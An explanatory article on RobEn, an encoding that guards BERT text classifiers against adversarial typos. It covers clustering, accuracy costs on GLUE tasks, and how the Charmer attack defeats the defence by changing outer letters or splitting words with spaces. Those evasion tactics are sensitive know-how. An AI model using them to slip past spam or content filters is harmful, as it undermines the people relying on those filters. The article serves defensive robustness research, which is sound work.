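(Both the article and Jia's thesis say in places that the algorithm minimises Φ, and the pseudocode in both accepts a merge if it lowers the score. This must be a slip, since both terms carry a minus sign and a lower Φ means a worse grouping. Elsewhere, both texts describe choosing the merge that increases Φ the most.)

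### The five words worked through

The example needs only the five typos in the table above. With all five words in one cluster, the attacker can reach one code from each word, so Stab is −1. The squared frequencies add up to

$$0.60^2+0.30^2+0.05^2+0.03^2+0.02^2=0.4538$$

The cluster has P = 1, so it loses 1 − 0.4538 = 0.5462 in fidelity, and

$$\Phi=0.3\times(-0.5462)+0.7\times(-1)\approx-0.864$$

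With five separate clusters, Fid is 0. "At" and "about" still have one reachable code each, because they are the most frequent candidates for all their typos. "Aunt" has two, its own and that of "at" (through "aut"). "Abrupt" also has two, its own and that of "about". "Abet" has four, since its three typos lead to "at", "aunt" and "about". This gives

$$\mathrm{Stab}=-(0.60+0.30+2\times0.05+2\times0.03+4\times0.02)=-1.14$$

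and Φ = 0.7 × (−1.14) = −0.798.

Now put "at", "aunt" and "abet" in one cluster and "about" and "abrupt" in another. Only "abet" still has a second reachable code, through "abot", so Stab is −1.02. The two clusters lose

$$0.67-\frac{0.3629}{0.67}\approx0.1284\quad\text{and}\quad0.33-\frac{0.0909}{0.33}\approx0.0545$$

in fidelity, or 0.1829 together. Φ is then 0.3 × (−0.1829) + 0.7 × (−1.02) ≈ −0.769, better than either extreme.

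Moving "abet" into the other cluster is better still, as it lowers the fidelity loss slightly to 0.1815. The attacker can still reach two codes from "abet", because "aet" gets the same code as "at".

| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −1.00 | −0.546 | −0.864 |
| All five separate | −1.14 | 0 | −0.798 |
| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | −1.02 | −0.183 | −0.769 |
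| at, aunt / about, abrupt, abet | −1.02 | −0.181 | −0.768 |

No other division of these words scores higher than the last one.

Small differences in Stab multiply over a text. In a text of twenty words drawn independently from these five, an attacker could reach on average 1.14²⁰ ≈ 13.7 codes with separate clusters, compared with 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.5 with either of the two-cluster divisions.

### How the algorithm finds the clusters

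There are too many ways to divide 100,000 words into clusters to try them all. The algorithm instead starts with every word in its own cluster. At each step, it considers every pair of clusters connected by at least one edge, calculates how merging them would change Φ, and makes the merge that raises Φ the most. It stops when no merge would raise Φ. This doesn't guarantee the best division, although it does find it in the example.

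| Step | Gain in stability × 0.7 | Loss in fidelity × 0.3 | Φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with five clusters | – | – | −0.798 |
| Merge "at" and "aunt" | 0.049 | 0.028 | −0.777 |
| Merge "about" and "abrupt" | 0.021 | 0.016 | −0.772 |
| Add "abet" to "about" and "abrupt" | 0.014 | 0.010 | −0.768 |
| Merge the two remaining clusters (rejected) | 0.014 | 0.109 | −0.864 |

The first merge adds more stability than the others because it helps two words. It reduces the reachable codes for "aunt" from two to one and for "abet" from four to three. The last merge would help only "abet", and it would make the two most common words indistinguishable.

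The weight γ controls how much merging occurs. Consider two words with frequencies p and q, where p is at least q, that share typos with each other and with no other word. If they are kept apart, the rarer word has two reachable codes. Merging them adds (1 − γ)q to the score through stability and subtracts 2γpq/(p + q) through fidelity, which is less than 2γq. At γ = 0.3, the value Jones and colleagues chose, the gain is 0.7q and the loss is below 0.6q, so such a pair always merges. From γ = 0.5 upwards, merging never raises the score. Their value therefore still allows plenty of merging and mainly prevents large clusters in which several frequent words would share a code.

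Jones and colleagues estimate that the running time grows in proportion to N²|E|, where |E| is the number of edges. There can be almost N merges, each step may compare up to |E| pairs, and each comparison takes up to about N operations. Clusters merge only along edges, so no merge joins two connected components. Their published code therefore computes the components first, then divides the agglomerative clustering between two parallel jobs.

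The score doesn't depend on what words mean. Every word is equally far from every other, so merging "dull" with "delightful" affects the score exactly as much as merging it with "dreadful" would if "delightful" and "dreadful" were equally frequent. Jones and colleagues mention that word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, could replace the lists of 0s and 1s, but they decided against this to avoid further assumptions. Jia gives a reason for caution about tailoring an encoding to particular tasks. Many tasks can safely treat paraphrases as identical, but a program that identifies authors needs the differences in style.

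Frequency is also an imperfect guide to a word's importance. Merging rare words changes this score little, yet a rare adjective can decide the label of a review, while "at" and "about" hardly ever do. The weighting makes sense for an encoding that must serve many tasks, but a developer with only one task could probably choose better clusters based on which words distinguish its labels.

### How chains merge words that share no typo

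No single edit can turn "at" and "about" into the same typo, because one edit can lengthen "at" to at most three letters and shorten "about" to no fewer than four. Grouping by connected components still puts them together, because "abet" shares a typo with each. The task doesn't require grouping them, since an attacker can't confuse the two words directly.

Chains of this kind can merge words with opposite meanings. "Boring" and "bracing" share no typo, but dropping the "o" turns "boring" into "bring", and both "bring" and "bracing" can become "braing". If the vocabulary contains "boring", "bring" and "bracing", all three get the same code. "Being" is in the same component because replacing one letter turns it into "bring", and it is the most common of the four words. "A boring film" and "A bracing film" then both become "a being from".

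An attacker's typos cannot turn these two sentences into the same text, so a classifier that reads the text directly could label both correctly. But the encoding gives both sentences the same codes. If the first is unfavourable and the second favourable, any classifier that receives only these codes will get at least one wrong, even when there are no typos.

Agglomerative clustering can cut chains, as it does between "at" and "about", but it doesn't remove them all. Its highest-scoring division of the five words groups "abet" with "abrupt", which share no typo and are linked only by "about". The second-highest-scoring division groups "abet" with "at" and "aunt", and merges only words that share typos. It scores lower because Φ depends on word frequencies and the number of reachable codes, not on whether two merged words could be confused.

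Chains arise because an attacker with one edit can move part of the way from one word to another. They can't form when the attacker may only reorder inner letters, because any two words then share either all of their permitted spellings or none. Each connected component contains only words that are reorderings of each other, such as "trial" and "trail", and the attacker can't change the code of any string, whether or not it is in the vocabulary. Any accuracy the encoding loses by merging words comes from merging pairs that the attacker can interchange.

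### What the encoding loses by ignoring context

The other avoidable loss comes from encoding each word on its own. Suppose "at" and "aunt" share the code "at", so "My aunt lives in Leeds" becomes "my at lives in Leeds". A reader who saw "My aut lives in Leeds" would recover "aunt" at once, because "at" makes no sense there. The encoding can't use context, so it erases the difference between the two words even in sentences where the neighbouring words show which one was meant.

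Jia points out that BERT, which receives the codes, makes heavy use of context and could in principle recover the original word. From "my at lives in Leeds", it might infer that this "at" stands for a person. But it has to learn to do this from the task's labelled examples, whose labels usually give no information about individual words. The neighbouring codes may also be ambiguous. Some of the accuracy lost by ignoring context is therefore due to the difficulty of learning to recover words, which more data could reduce.

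BERT can't recover the difference when two sentences have identical codes, as the two film sentences do. Context would have helped here too. The chain from "boring" to "bracing" runs through "bring", which doesn't fit grammatically in "A bring film". An encoding that used the rest of the sentence could ignore that link and give "boring" and "bracing" different codes here. RobEn builds its graph from isolated words, so it keeps the link even in sentences where "bring" is impossible.

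Adding context is hard because the attacker can misspell the context too. If the code of "aut" depended on whether "my" came before it, an attacker might change that code by editing "my", so one typo could alter the codes of several words. Jones and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between context and robust encodings, but they describe stable contextual encodings as a technical challenge for future work. In principle, they add, a corrector that always restored the original word would be as stable as their clusters and preserve more information. But existing correctors make mistakes, and an attacker can search for typos that cause them.

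### Why exact robust accuracy becomes computable

Nobody can test an ordinary classifier on all 10⁹⁷ versions of an average film review under the per-word attack. With RobEn, most of those versions have the same code, and g must give the same answer whenever it receives the same code. It is therefore enough to test each reachable code once. If B_α(x) is the set of codes reachable from a text x, then

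$$\min_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\mathbf 1[g(\alpha(\tilde x))=y]=\min_{z\in B_\alpha(x)}\mathbf 1[g(z)=y]$$

The left side is the definition of being robustly right, and the right side is a short calculation when few codes are reachable. Because the encoding treats words separately, the codes are easy to list:

$$B_\alpha(x)=B_\pi(x_1)\times B_\pi(x_2)\times\dots\times B_\pi(x_L)$$

The four words of "The movie was miserable" have 728 permitted spellings between them, so looking up those 728 is enough to find every code that each word can produce. If "movie" had two reachable codes and the other words one each, the classifier would need to run only twice to settle the matter for all 431,842,320 versions of the sentence. (The two codes are an assumption for illustration.)

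The codes must be discrete. Jia compares RobEn with a 2018 proposal for robust features, in which a small change to the input produces only a small change in a set of numbers. That alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, since a small change in those numbers might still change the classifier's output a lot. With RobEn, any classifier gives the same output for inputs with identical codes, so the guarantee holds for BERT or any other network without analyzing its internal calculations.

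The next table gives the share of test examples with exactly one reachable code. For these examples, the attacker can't change the input to the classifier.

| Task | Connected components | Agglomerative clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.9% | 65.6% |
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 72.7% | 62.7% |
| Questions and possible answers (QNLI) | 54.6% | 36.6% |
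| Inference, mixed sources (MNLI) | 45.3% | 35.4% |
| Inference, earlier challenges (RTE) | 40.4% | 25.2% |
| **Average** | **61.9%** | **45.9%** |

Even on SST-2 and RTE, the two extremes, most examples have fewer than nine reachable codes. A few have very many because the counts for individual words multiply. Jones and colleagues stopped at 10,000 codes and assumed that the attacker succeeds on any example above that limit. Only 0.009% of test examples exceeded it, so this assumption can make the reported robust accuracies only slightly too low.

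The connected components were designed for perfect stability, but they don't reach 100% because the guarantee covers only words in the vocabulary. A surname two edits away from the nearest vocabulary word gets the code for "unknown". An attacker can turn it into a typo of that word with one edit, and it then gets that word's code. Texts with unusual names or technical terms therefore remain somewhat exposed, even under the most stable version of the encoding.

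The same method works when an attacker may edit at most b words. One then tries only the combinations of codes in which at most b words have changed. Jones and colleagues note that earlier methods of proof couldn't use such a limit and gave the same guarantee whether the attacker edited one word or all of them.

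## What robust encodings cost in accuracy

In 2020, Jones and colleagues tested RobEn on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of nine language-understanding tasks. Agglomerative clusters lowered BERT's average standard accuracy from 86.2% to 76.1%, and its robust accuracy was 71.3% against the attack that allows one edit per word. Without a defence, BERT's accuracy fell to 6.6% under a much less thorough attack. In all these tests, the attacker could not change the first or last letter of any word. A later attack that can change those letters defeats RobEn.

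### The tasks and the attacks

In SST-2, the classifier judges whether a film review is favourable. In MRPC it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP whether two questions do. The other three are inference tasks. In MNLI and RTE, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Jones and colleagues left out two GLUE tasks because they are scored by correlation, which can't be broken down into right and wrong answers. They left out another because most systems did no better than always giving the most common answer.

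*Robust Encodings: A Framework for Combating Adversarial Typos* compared RobEn with plain BERT and two other defences. Data augmentation added four randomly misspelt copies of each training example. The typo corrector was the 2019 network, retrained for each task, with the neutral fallback, which replaces unknown words with "a".

RobEn's robust accuracy is exact, because the classifier could be run on every reachable code. The other systems were tested with a beam search, which alters one word at a time and keeps only the five most promising versions of the text. For longer words, the search tried only dropping an inner letter, which covers seven of the 389 permitted misspellings of "miserable". For short words, it tried only four random misspellings.

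| System | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under beam search | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% | at most 12.2% |
| BERT with typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | at most 35.3% |
| RobEn, connected components | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, agglomerative clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Comparing the two attacks on RobEn shows that the beam search overstated accuracy under attack by 2.1 points with agglomerative clusters and 0.6 with connected components. It probably overstated accuracy more for the typo corrector, which can produce many different outputs from the misspellings of one text. A stronger attack could lower plain BERT's accuracy by at most another 6.6 points.

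Data augmentation lowered standard accuracy by three points and gave little protection. On MRPC, the augmented model even did worse under attack than plain BERT (1.0% against 10.0%). The corrector lowered standard accuracy by eight points and RobEn's agglomerative clusters lowered it by ten, but RobEn lost only another 4.8 points under attack. About two thirds of the gap between BERT's standard accuracy and RobEn's robust accuracy therefore comes from lower accuracy on unaltered text.

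Agglomerative clusters did better than connected components on both measures, by 3.4 points in standard accuracy and 1.3 in robust accuracy. (The article's text gives the first gain as 2.8 points, which doesn't match its own table. The gain under beam search is 2.8 points, so the two numbers may have been confused.)

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their own version of RobEn on SST-2. BERT's standard accuracy was 92.43% without a defence, 88.53% with a typo corrector and 83.94% with RobEn's agglomerative clusters. RobEn's loss of 8.5 points was similar to the 10.7 points lost in the original experiment.

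### The loss on each task

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The last three columns give the loss of standard accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | BERT | RobEn, agglomerative | Loss, agglomerative | Loss, connected components | Loss, typo corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 87.7% | 83.8% | 3.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3% | 85.0% | 6.3 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
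| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8% | 83.1% | 10.7 | 13.2 | 4.2 |
| Inference, earlier challenges (RTE) | 71.1% | 59.2% | 11.9 | 18.4 | 16.2 |
| Questions and possible answers (QNLI) | 88.6% | 76.6% | 12.0 | 15.3 | 8.1 |
| Inference, mixed sources (MNLI) | 84.6% | 69.1% | 15.5 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| **Average** | **86.2%** | **76.1%** | **10.1** | **13.5** | **8.0** |

Jones and colleagues report one figure per task, with no margin of error. Plain BERT's scores differ by up to 0.3 points between two of their tables, so the order of RTE and QNLI isn't meaningful. But the difference between MRPC and MNLI is far too large to dismiss this way.

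The loss on RTE is worse than it looks, because BERT lost more than half of its advantage over random guessing. Guessing gets 50% on a task with two labels, so that advantage was only 21.1 points. On MNLI, which has three labels, guessing gets 33%, and BERT lost about 30% of its advantage. On MRPC it lost about 10%. These shares are too low if one label is more common, because always choosing that label beats random guessing. RobEn's robust accuracy on RTE is 49.8%, no better than guessing.

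Even on unaltered text, RobEn was more accurate than the typo corrector on two tasks, by 2.9 points on MRPC and 4.3 points on RTE. So although a corrector's output looks more like English than RobEn's does, it doesn't always preserve more of the information a task needs.

### Why inference tasks may lose more

The experiment didn't test why the losses differ, so any explanation is an inference from other evidence.

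The three inference tasks and the paraphrase tasks all involve comparing two texts, yet the paraphrase tasks lost the least accuracy. One possible reason is that RobEn gives a word the same code wherever it occurs. If two news reports mention "Trebek", both contain the same code, so a classifier can still detect the shared word. Such overlap is good evidence for a paraphrase. Inference more often depends on how different words are related, such as whether a "host" is a "presenter", and merging either word with an unrelated one obscures the relation.

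Nguyen and Chen show how the encoding changes a sentence about the television presenter Alex Trebek. "Host" becomes "heart", and the presenter "is recovering from a mother heart attack in less angeles". The topic is still recognisable, but a classifier could hardly tell from this text whether a man with a minor illness was in Los Angeles. They note that some tasks need only a few clues from the input, while others depend on the exact wording.

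Experiments that remove words give some support to this explanation. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) trained and tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on several GLUE tasks with all the nouns deleted from the texts.

| Task | Loss without nouns | Loss with RobEn's agglomerative clusters |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
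| QQP | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| MRPC | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| MNLI | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| QNLI | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| RTE | 22.7 | 11.9 |

The inference tasks again lost the most accuracy. The RTE result needs caution because accuracy fell to 47.3%, which suggests the model learned nothing useful from the remaining words. SST-2 fits the pattern less well, since it lost the least when nouns were removed but lost more than either paraphrase task with RobEn. Film reviews express much of their opinion in adjectives, and deleting those lowered SST-2 accuracy by 7.1 points. RobEn also merges adjectives, such as "bad" with "bold" in the connected components.

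RobEn also changes the words that matter most to inference. Each cluster takes the code of its most frequent member, so RobEn tends to keep common function words and replace rarer words. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) reports that removing nouns, verbs or adverbs from MNLI lowered BERT's accuracy the most, while removing conjunctions or numerals had little effect.

Some of the loss may come from BERT's earlier training rather than from missing information. BERT learned from ordinary English, but here it has to classify text in which many words stand for others. According to Nguyen and Chen, a classifier trained on ordinary text doesn't work on RobEn's output without further training. Jones and colleagues did train BERT on encoded examples of each task, but these contained much less text than BERT had already learned from.

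Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) show in *Oolong* that such a mismatch can reduce accuracy even when the input keeps all its information. They took models trained on ordinary text and shuffled the rows of numbers that represent vocabulary entries, so that each entry received another's row. Different words still had different representations, but accuracy on GLUE fell sharply, and further training on 15 million tokens didn't restore it. Reordering the words to resemble French or Japanese phrases reduced accuracy only slightly.

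RobEn changes the input much less than this shuffle does, because the most frequent word in each cluster keeps its usual code. The experiment therefore shows that a mismatch can reduce accuracy, but not how much of RobEn's ten-point loss it explains. Training a model from the start on encoded English would help separate the two causes. The mismatch would account for any accuracy that model recovered, and the encoding itself would account for more of the remaining loss.

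A shortage of labelled examples doesn't explain the pattern of accuracy losses well. MNLI lost the most accuracy even though it has about 393,000 training examples, the most of the six tasks, while MRPC lost the least with fewer than 4,000.

### How much merging is worthwhile

Jones and colleagues measured accuracy on SST-2 at several values of γ, the weight on fidelity, starting from 0 (the connected components). As γ rose, standard accuracy rose, because BERT could distinguish more words. But the gap between standard and robust accuracy also widened, because attackers could reach more codes. Robust accuracy is what remains:

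$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(\gamma)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}(\gamma)-\mathrm{gap}(\gamma)$$

At low values of γ, separating words raised standard accuracy more than it widened the gap between standard and robust accuracy, so robust accuracy rose. Beyond a certain point, the gap grew faster than standard accuracy, and robust accuracy fell. Robust accuracy therefore peaks at a lower γ than standard accuracy does.

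Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3 for every task, and their published code includes other values only for SST-2, so how the results vary across the full range of γ is unknown for the other tasks. But the main results show the percentage-point change from γ = 0 to γ = 0.3.

| Task | Standard accuracy | Gap | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | +2.5 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| MRPC | +3.9 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
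| QQP | +0.8 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| QNLI | +3.3 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| MNLI | +3.4 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| RTE | +6.5 | +3.3 | +3.2 |
| **Average** | **+3.4** | **+2.1** | **+1.3** |

The change raised robust accuracy on five tasks and lowered it on QQP, so the best encoding depends on the task. The benefit was largest on RTE, where BERT's standard accuracy with connected components had been 52.7%, barely above guessing.

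### Four edited words do all the damage

On every task, an attacker can do the worst possible damage to RobEn by editing at most four words per text. Misspelling a word has no effect if all its permitted spellings have the same code. An attacker can change the prediction only through the remaining words, and there are usually few of them.

This also explains much of why the additional loss under attack differs between tasks. The attack lowers accuracy by another 2.4 points on SST-2, where most examples have only one reachable code, and by another 9.4 points on RTE, where only a quarter do.

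RobEn lowers standard accuracy by the same ten points whether the attacker can edit one word or every word. That loss is hard to justify if a less drastic defence can handle the weaker attack. With one edit per review, the 2019 typo corrector had a standard accuracy of 88.3% and a robust accuracy of 75.0% on film reviews. RobEn has a standard accuracy of 83.1% on SST-2, and its robust accuracy against one edit is at least 80.7%, since that is its accuracy when every word may change. RobEn is still more robust, but by about six to eight points, rather than the 27.5 that Jones and colleagues found when the attacker could edit any number of words.

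### What a different set of edits costs

Jones and colleagues also built connected components for an attacker who can arrange a word's inner letters in any order. The loss of standard accuracy was much smaller in this case.

| Permitted edits | Encoding | BERT under beam search | RobEn, standard | RobEn, robust | Loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inner-letter edit per word | Connected components | 6.6% | 72.7% | 70.0% | 13.5 points |
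| One inner-letter edit per word | Agglomerative clusters | 6.6% | 76.1% | 71.3% | 10.1 points |
| Any order of inner letters | Connected components | 15.7% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 4.8 points |

Standard and robust accuracy are equal in the last row because reordering a word's inner letters doesn't change its cluster. The cluster depends only on the word's first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order and its last letter.

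The first and last rows use the same vocabulary, tasks and clustering method, so the edits explain the difference of almost nine points. The cause is how often different words can become the same typo, not how many misspellings each word has. A long word such as "miserable" has 5,040 reorderings but only 390 spellings within one edit, yet single edits link words into long chains that reordering can't create.

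Even the smaller loss varied by task: nothing on MRPC, 0.6 points on SST-2, 4.3 on QQP, 5.5 on QNLI, 8.4 on MNLI and 9.7 on RTE. Few English words are reorderings of each other like "trial" and "trail", so merging such words probably doesn't account for eight or nine points. A more likely cause is that names and technical terms outside the vocabulary all receive the code for "unknown". If so, much of the loss is avoidable, because sorting the inner letters gives any string a stable code, even if it isn't in the vocabulary. BERT would still have to learn what the new codes mean.

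### How many attacks justify the loss

Whether ten points is too much depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the inputs and the rest arrive unaltered. If a classifier has standard accuracy s and accuracy r on attacked inputs, its overall accuracy is

$$A(q)=(1-q)\,s+q\,r$$

Let s₀ and r₀ be the figures for a classifier without RobEn, and s₁ and r₁ the figures with it. The two are equally accurate when

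$$q^*=\frac{s_0-s_1}{(s_0-s_1)+(r_1-r_0)}$$

Compared with plain BERT, RobEn loses 10.1 points of accuracy on unaltered text and gains 64.7 under attack. It is therefore more accurate overall once attackers alter more than about 13.5% of inputs, which is 10.1/(10.1 + 64.7). Compared with the typo corrector, RobEn loses 2.1 points and gains 36.0, so the threshold falls to about 5.5%.

These break-even shares are upper limits for attackers who find the worst permitted edits, because the other systems' accuracies come from the beam search, which overstates their robust accuracy and so understates RobEn's gain. If plain BERT's true robust accuracy were zero, its break-even share would be 12.4%, so the exact value lies between 12.4% and 13.5%. The corrector's share could be between 2.9% and 5.5%.

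On these averages, neither the corrector nor data augmentation is ever the best choice. Plain BERT is more accurate than both when attacks are rare, and as attacks become more frequent, RobEn becomes more accurate than BERT before either of them does. The best choice also depends on the task.

| Task | RobEn beats plain BERT above | RobEn beats the corrector above |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 5.2% | 0% |
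| QQP | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| SST-2 | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| QNLI | 14.4% | 9.0% |
| RTE | 19.9% | 0% |
| MNLI | 20.0% | 14.6% |

A zero means that RobEn was already more accurate on unaltered text. On SST-2, the corrector is the best of the three only at attack rates between about 9% and 19%.

Weaker attackers raise the break-even share. With one edit per film review, it is between 39% and 48% based on the 2019 corrector's figures, depending on RobEn's exact robust accuracy against one edit. This estimate combines two separate experiments, and the earlier attack also excluded short words and stopwords. An attacker who can't query the classifier, or who chooses typos at random, would also reduce plain BERT's accuracy less than the beam search did.

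The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that attackers choose inputs regardless of their label. Spammers, however, misspell only spam. If 20% of messages are spam and spammers misspell half of them, q is 10%, but all the attacked messages are spam. A developer would then need separate error rates for spam and legitimate mail, and a judgement about which mistake is worse, neither of which the GLUE experiment provides.

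The choice of γ should also depend on the expected attack rate, q. Overall accuracy equals standard accuracy minus q times the gap between standard and robust accuracy, so choosing γ for the highest robust accuracy, as Jones and colleagues did, is right only if attackers alter every input. With fewer attacks, a higher γ would probably be better, because it raises accuracy on unaltered texts and lowers it only on attacked ones. On QQP, the connected components are more robust than the agglomerative clusters, but they give higher overall accuracy only when attackers alter more than half of the questions.

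## What happens when the attacker's restrictions are lifted

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a program called Charmer to attack two defences, the 2019 typo corrector and RobEn. Under the usual restrictions on the attacker, Charmer overturned 0.96% of RobEn's correct answers on film reviews. Lifting one restriction raised this to 98.09%. With no restrictions, Charmer overturned every correct answer from both defences.

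### How Charmer searches

Charmer changes one character at a time. It first puts a space at each position in the text and measures how much this lowers the classifier's score for the correct label relative to the other labels. At the 20 positions with the largest effect, it then tries every available character, as well as deletion, and keeps the most damaging change. If the classifier still gives the correct answer, Charmer repeats the process on the altered text, up to ten times on SST-2.

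The SST-2 reviews contain 55 different characters, so an average round of the Charmer attack takes about 1,330 queries to the classifier: 214 to rank the positions and 1,120 to try the edits. The attack needs the classifier's scores as well as its answers. Charmer keeps only one version of the review after each round, so it can miss successful attacks, and its results are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy.

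Without a defence, BERT lost 97% to 100% of its correct answers on five tasks. On SST-2, Charmer needed an average of 1.47 edits per review.

### Lifting one restriction at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the corrector in front of an existing BERT classifier, and for RobEn they trained a new BERT on the agglomerative clusters. They then lifted the five restrictions one at a time, keeping the other four in place. The attack accuracies below are calculated from their success rates and the standard accuracies on SST-2 (88.53% with the corrector and 83.94% with RobEn).

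| Restriction lifted | What the attacker may now do | Corrector, attack success | Corrector, attack accuracy | RobEn, attack success | RobEn, attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.34% | 26.3% | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| Length | edit words under four letters | 74.61% | 22.5% | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| Repeat | edit the same word twice | 74.09% | 22.9% | 5.46% | 79.4% |
| Last | change a word's last letter | 93.91% | 5.4% | 71.72% | 23.7% |
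| First | change a word's first letter | 98.58% | 1.3% | 88.93% | 9.3% |
| LowEng | use spaces, punctuation and other characters besides lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 0.7% | 98.09% | 1.6% |
| All five | all of these | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The corrector did badly against Charmer even under the five restrictions. Pruthi and colleagues had measured 68.0% accuracy after two edits, but Charmer could make up to ten, and it could replace a letter with any other letter, not just its keyboard neighbours. Jones and colleagues ran a beam search against their own version of the corrector, which left it with 53.2% on SST-2. That is higher than Charmer left it, although their rules allowed every edit that Charmer could make under the restrictions. Their search therefore probably overstated the corrector's robustness by a wide margin and understated RobEn's lead on the edits it was built for.

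The attacks in the first two rows use only edits that RobEn was designed to withstand, which include misspellings of short words. In each case, Charmer overturned 7 of 732 correct answers. This fits the exact calculation from 2020, in which the worst permitted edits overturned 2.9% of the correct answers on SST-2.

The other rows show attacks that RobEn was not designed for. Changing an outer letter did a great deal of harm, while a second edit to the same word did little. RobEn looks up each misspelling in a set of typos of vocabulary words, and every typo in that set keeps the first and last letters of its word. If the attacker changes the first letter of "charming", RobEn gives the result the code of some other word or the code for "unknown". The corrector has a similar weakness, because its network receives the first and last letters separately and was trained on typos that never changed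 them.

Putting a space inside a word gets around the rule about outer letters without breaking it. Charmer changed "astounding" to "asto nding", which keeps the "a" at the beginning and the "g" at the end. RobEn treats this as two words, with "o" and "n" as new outer letters, and outputs "also nothing", so a single edit removes a word of praise and adds one that sounds like criticism. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three examples of successful attacks on RobEn, and five of the six edits in them put a space inside a word. Their experiment doesn't separate spaces from punctuation and unusual letters, so it doesn't show how much of the 98.09% is due to spaces alone.

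Without restrictions on the attacker, the corrector even made attacks slightly easier. Charmer needed 1.28 edits per review against the corrector, compared with 1.47 against BERT alone. A corrector can turn a harmless fragment into misleading words, as when it changed "ch rming" into "cold running".

### Was the robustness false?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind give a false impression of robustness. This fails as a criticism of RobEn's guarantee, because Jones and colleagues claimed robustness only to typos "in the family considered", which excludes changes to outer letters. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, researchers who attack a defence should stay within its stated threat model, meaning its assumptions about what the attacker can do. By that standard, the 0.96% result is the one that tests the guarantee,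 and RobEn passed.

The criticism is much stronger when applied to how well RobEn would protect a real filter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that threat models should not contain unrealistic constraints. Its examples are about how much the attacker knows, but the same reasoning applies to edits. A spammer is free to change the first letter of a word. The restriction to lowercase English letters also excludes most look-alike characters of the kind that Lee and colleagues found in fraud emails. The evidence that real attackers use spaces is weaker. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that they do, but cite the paper on TextBugger, which is itself a research program.

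On SST-2, the restrictions mostly left the altered texts further from the originals, which undercuts one possible reason for imposing them. Successful attacks against the corrector took 2.08 edits with the restrictions and 1.28 without, and the unrestricted versions scored higher for similarity in meaning to the originals (0.90 against 0.85). A program produced those scores, and human readers might judge some of the edits differently. In an attack on an undefended classifier, Charmer changed "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched", which removes the negation that the correct label depended on.

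So the guarantee is true, but its practical value depends on how many attackers happen to respect it. If none do and all have an attack as good as Charmer, then accuracy under attack is zero with either defence or with none. Plain BERT is then the best choice however common attacks are, because the 8.5 points of standard accuracy that RobEn gives up buy nothing. Suppose instead that attackers alter 20% of the reviews and some of them keep to the restrictions. RobEn then gives higher overall accuracy than plain BERT if at least 42% of the attacks stay within the restrictions. (This uses Charmer's figures for both classifiers, 83.1% and 3.1% under restricted attack, and zero under unrestricted attack.)

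### What later attacks add

A search found no independent replication of this experiment on the corrector or RobEn. Later work is relevant to two of its weak points, the meaning of the altered texts and the attacker's access to the classifier.

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Charmer and other attacks on "decision models", which receive a text with instructions and a list of options, and return a choice. On the four groups of data where they ran every text-editing attack, Charmer had the highest success rate but needed the most queries. They also checked whether each altered text kept its correct label, by requiring two other language models to recover it. Against one model, Jev, the attacks together succeeded on 93.9% of the film reviews it had classified correctly, but this fell to 73.5% when they counted only altered texts that passed the check. Over all their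 data, the rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6%.

Some of the rejected texts may have been valid attacks that also fooled the checking models, so the lower figures may be too low. The pooled attacks also included some that replace words or rewrite sentences. But even if a check removed the same share of Charmer's successes against RobEn as it did on these film reviews, Charmer's success rate would still be about 77%, so invalid edits are unlikely to explain the jump from 0.96%.

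Access to the classifier makes a bigger difference. When Lan and colleagues tested the texts built against Jev on five other models, 17% to 39% of the texts succeeded on the same film review task after the check. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that Charmer's altered texts worked much less well on models it hadn't queried. An attacker who can't query a filter thousands of times would do less damage than the table suggests. But RobEn's clusters are public, so anyone can look up which misspellings change a word's code.

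The rule against new English words, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues adopted for CLIP in 2025, would have stopped only some of the printed attacks on RobEn. It excludes "no an" (for "nolan") and "desp rate", which contains "rate", but it allows "asto nding" and "aff ecting". The proof method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* covers every text within k character edits, including edits to spaces and outer letters, but k has to be very small.

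### What wider clusters would cost

Developers could rebuild RobEn's clusters for an attacker with more freedom. A search found no measurement of how much accuracy this would lose if the attacker could change a word's first or last letter or the spaces between words, so the following is reasoning from how the clusters work.

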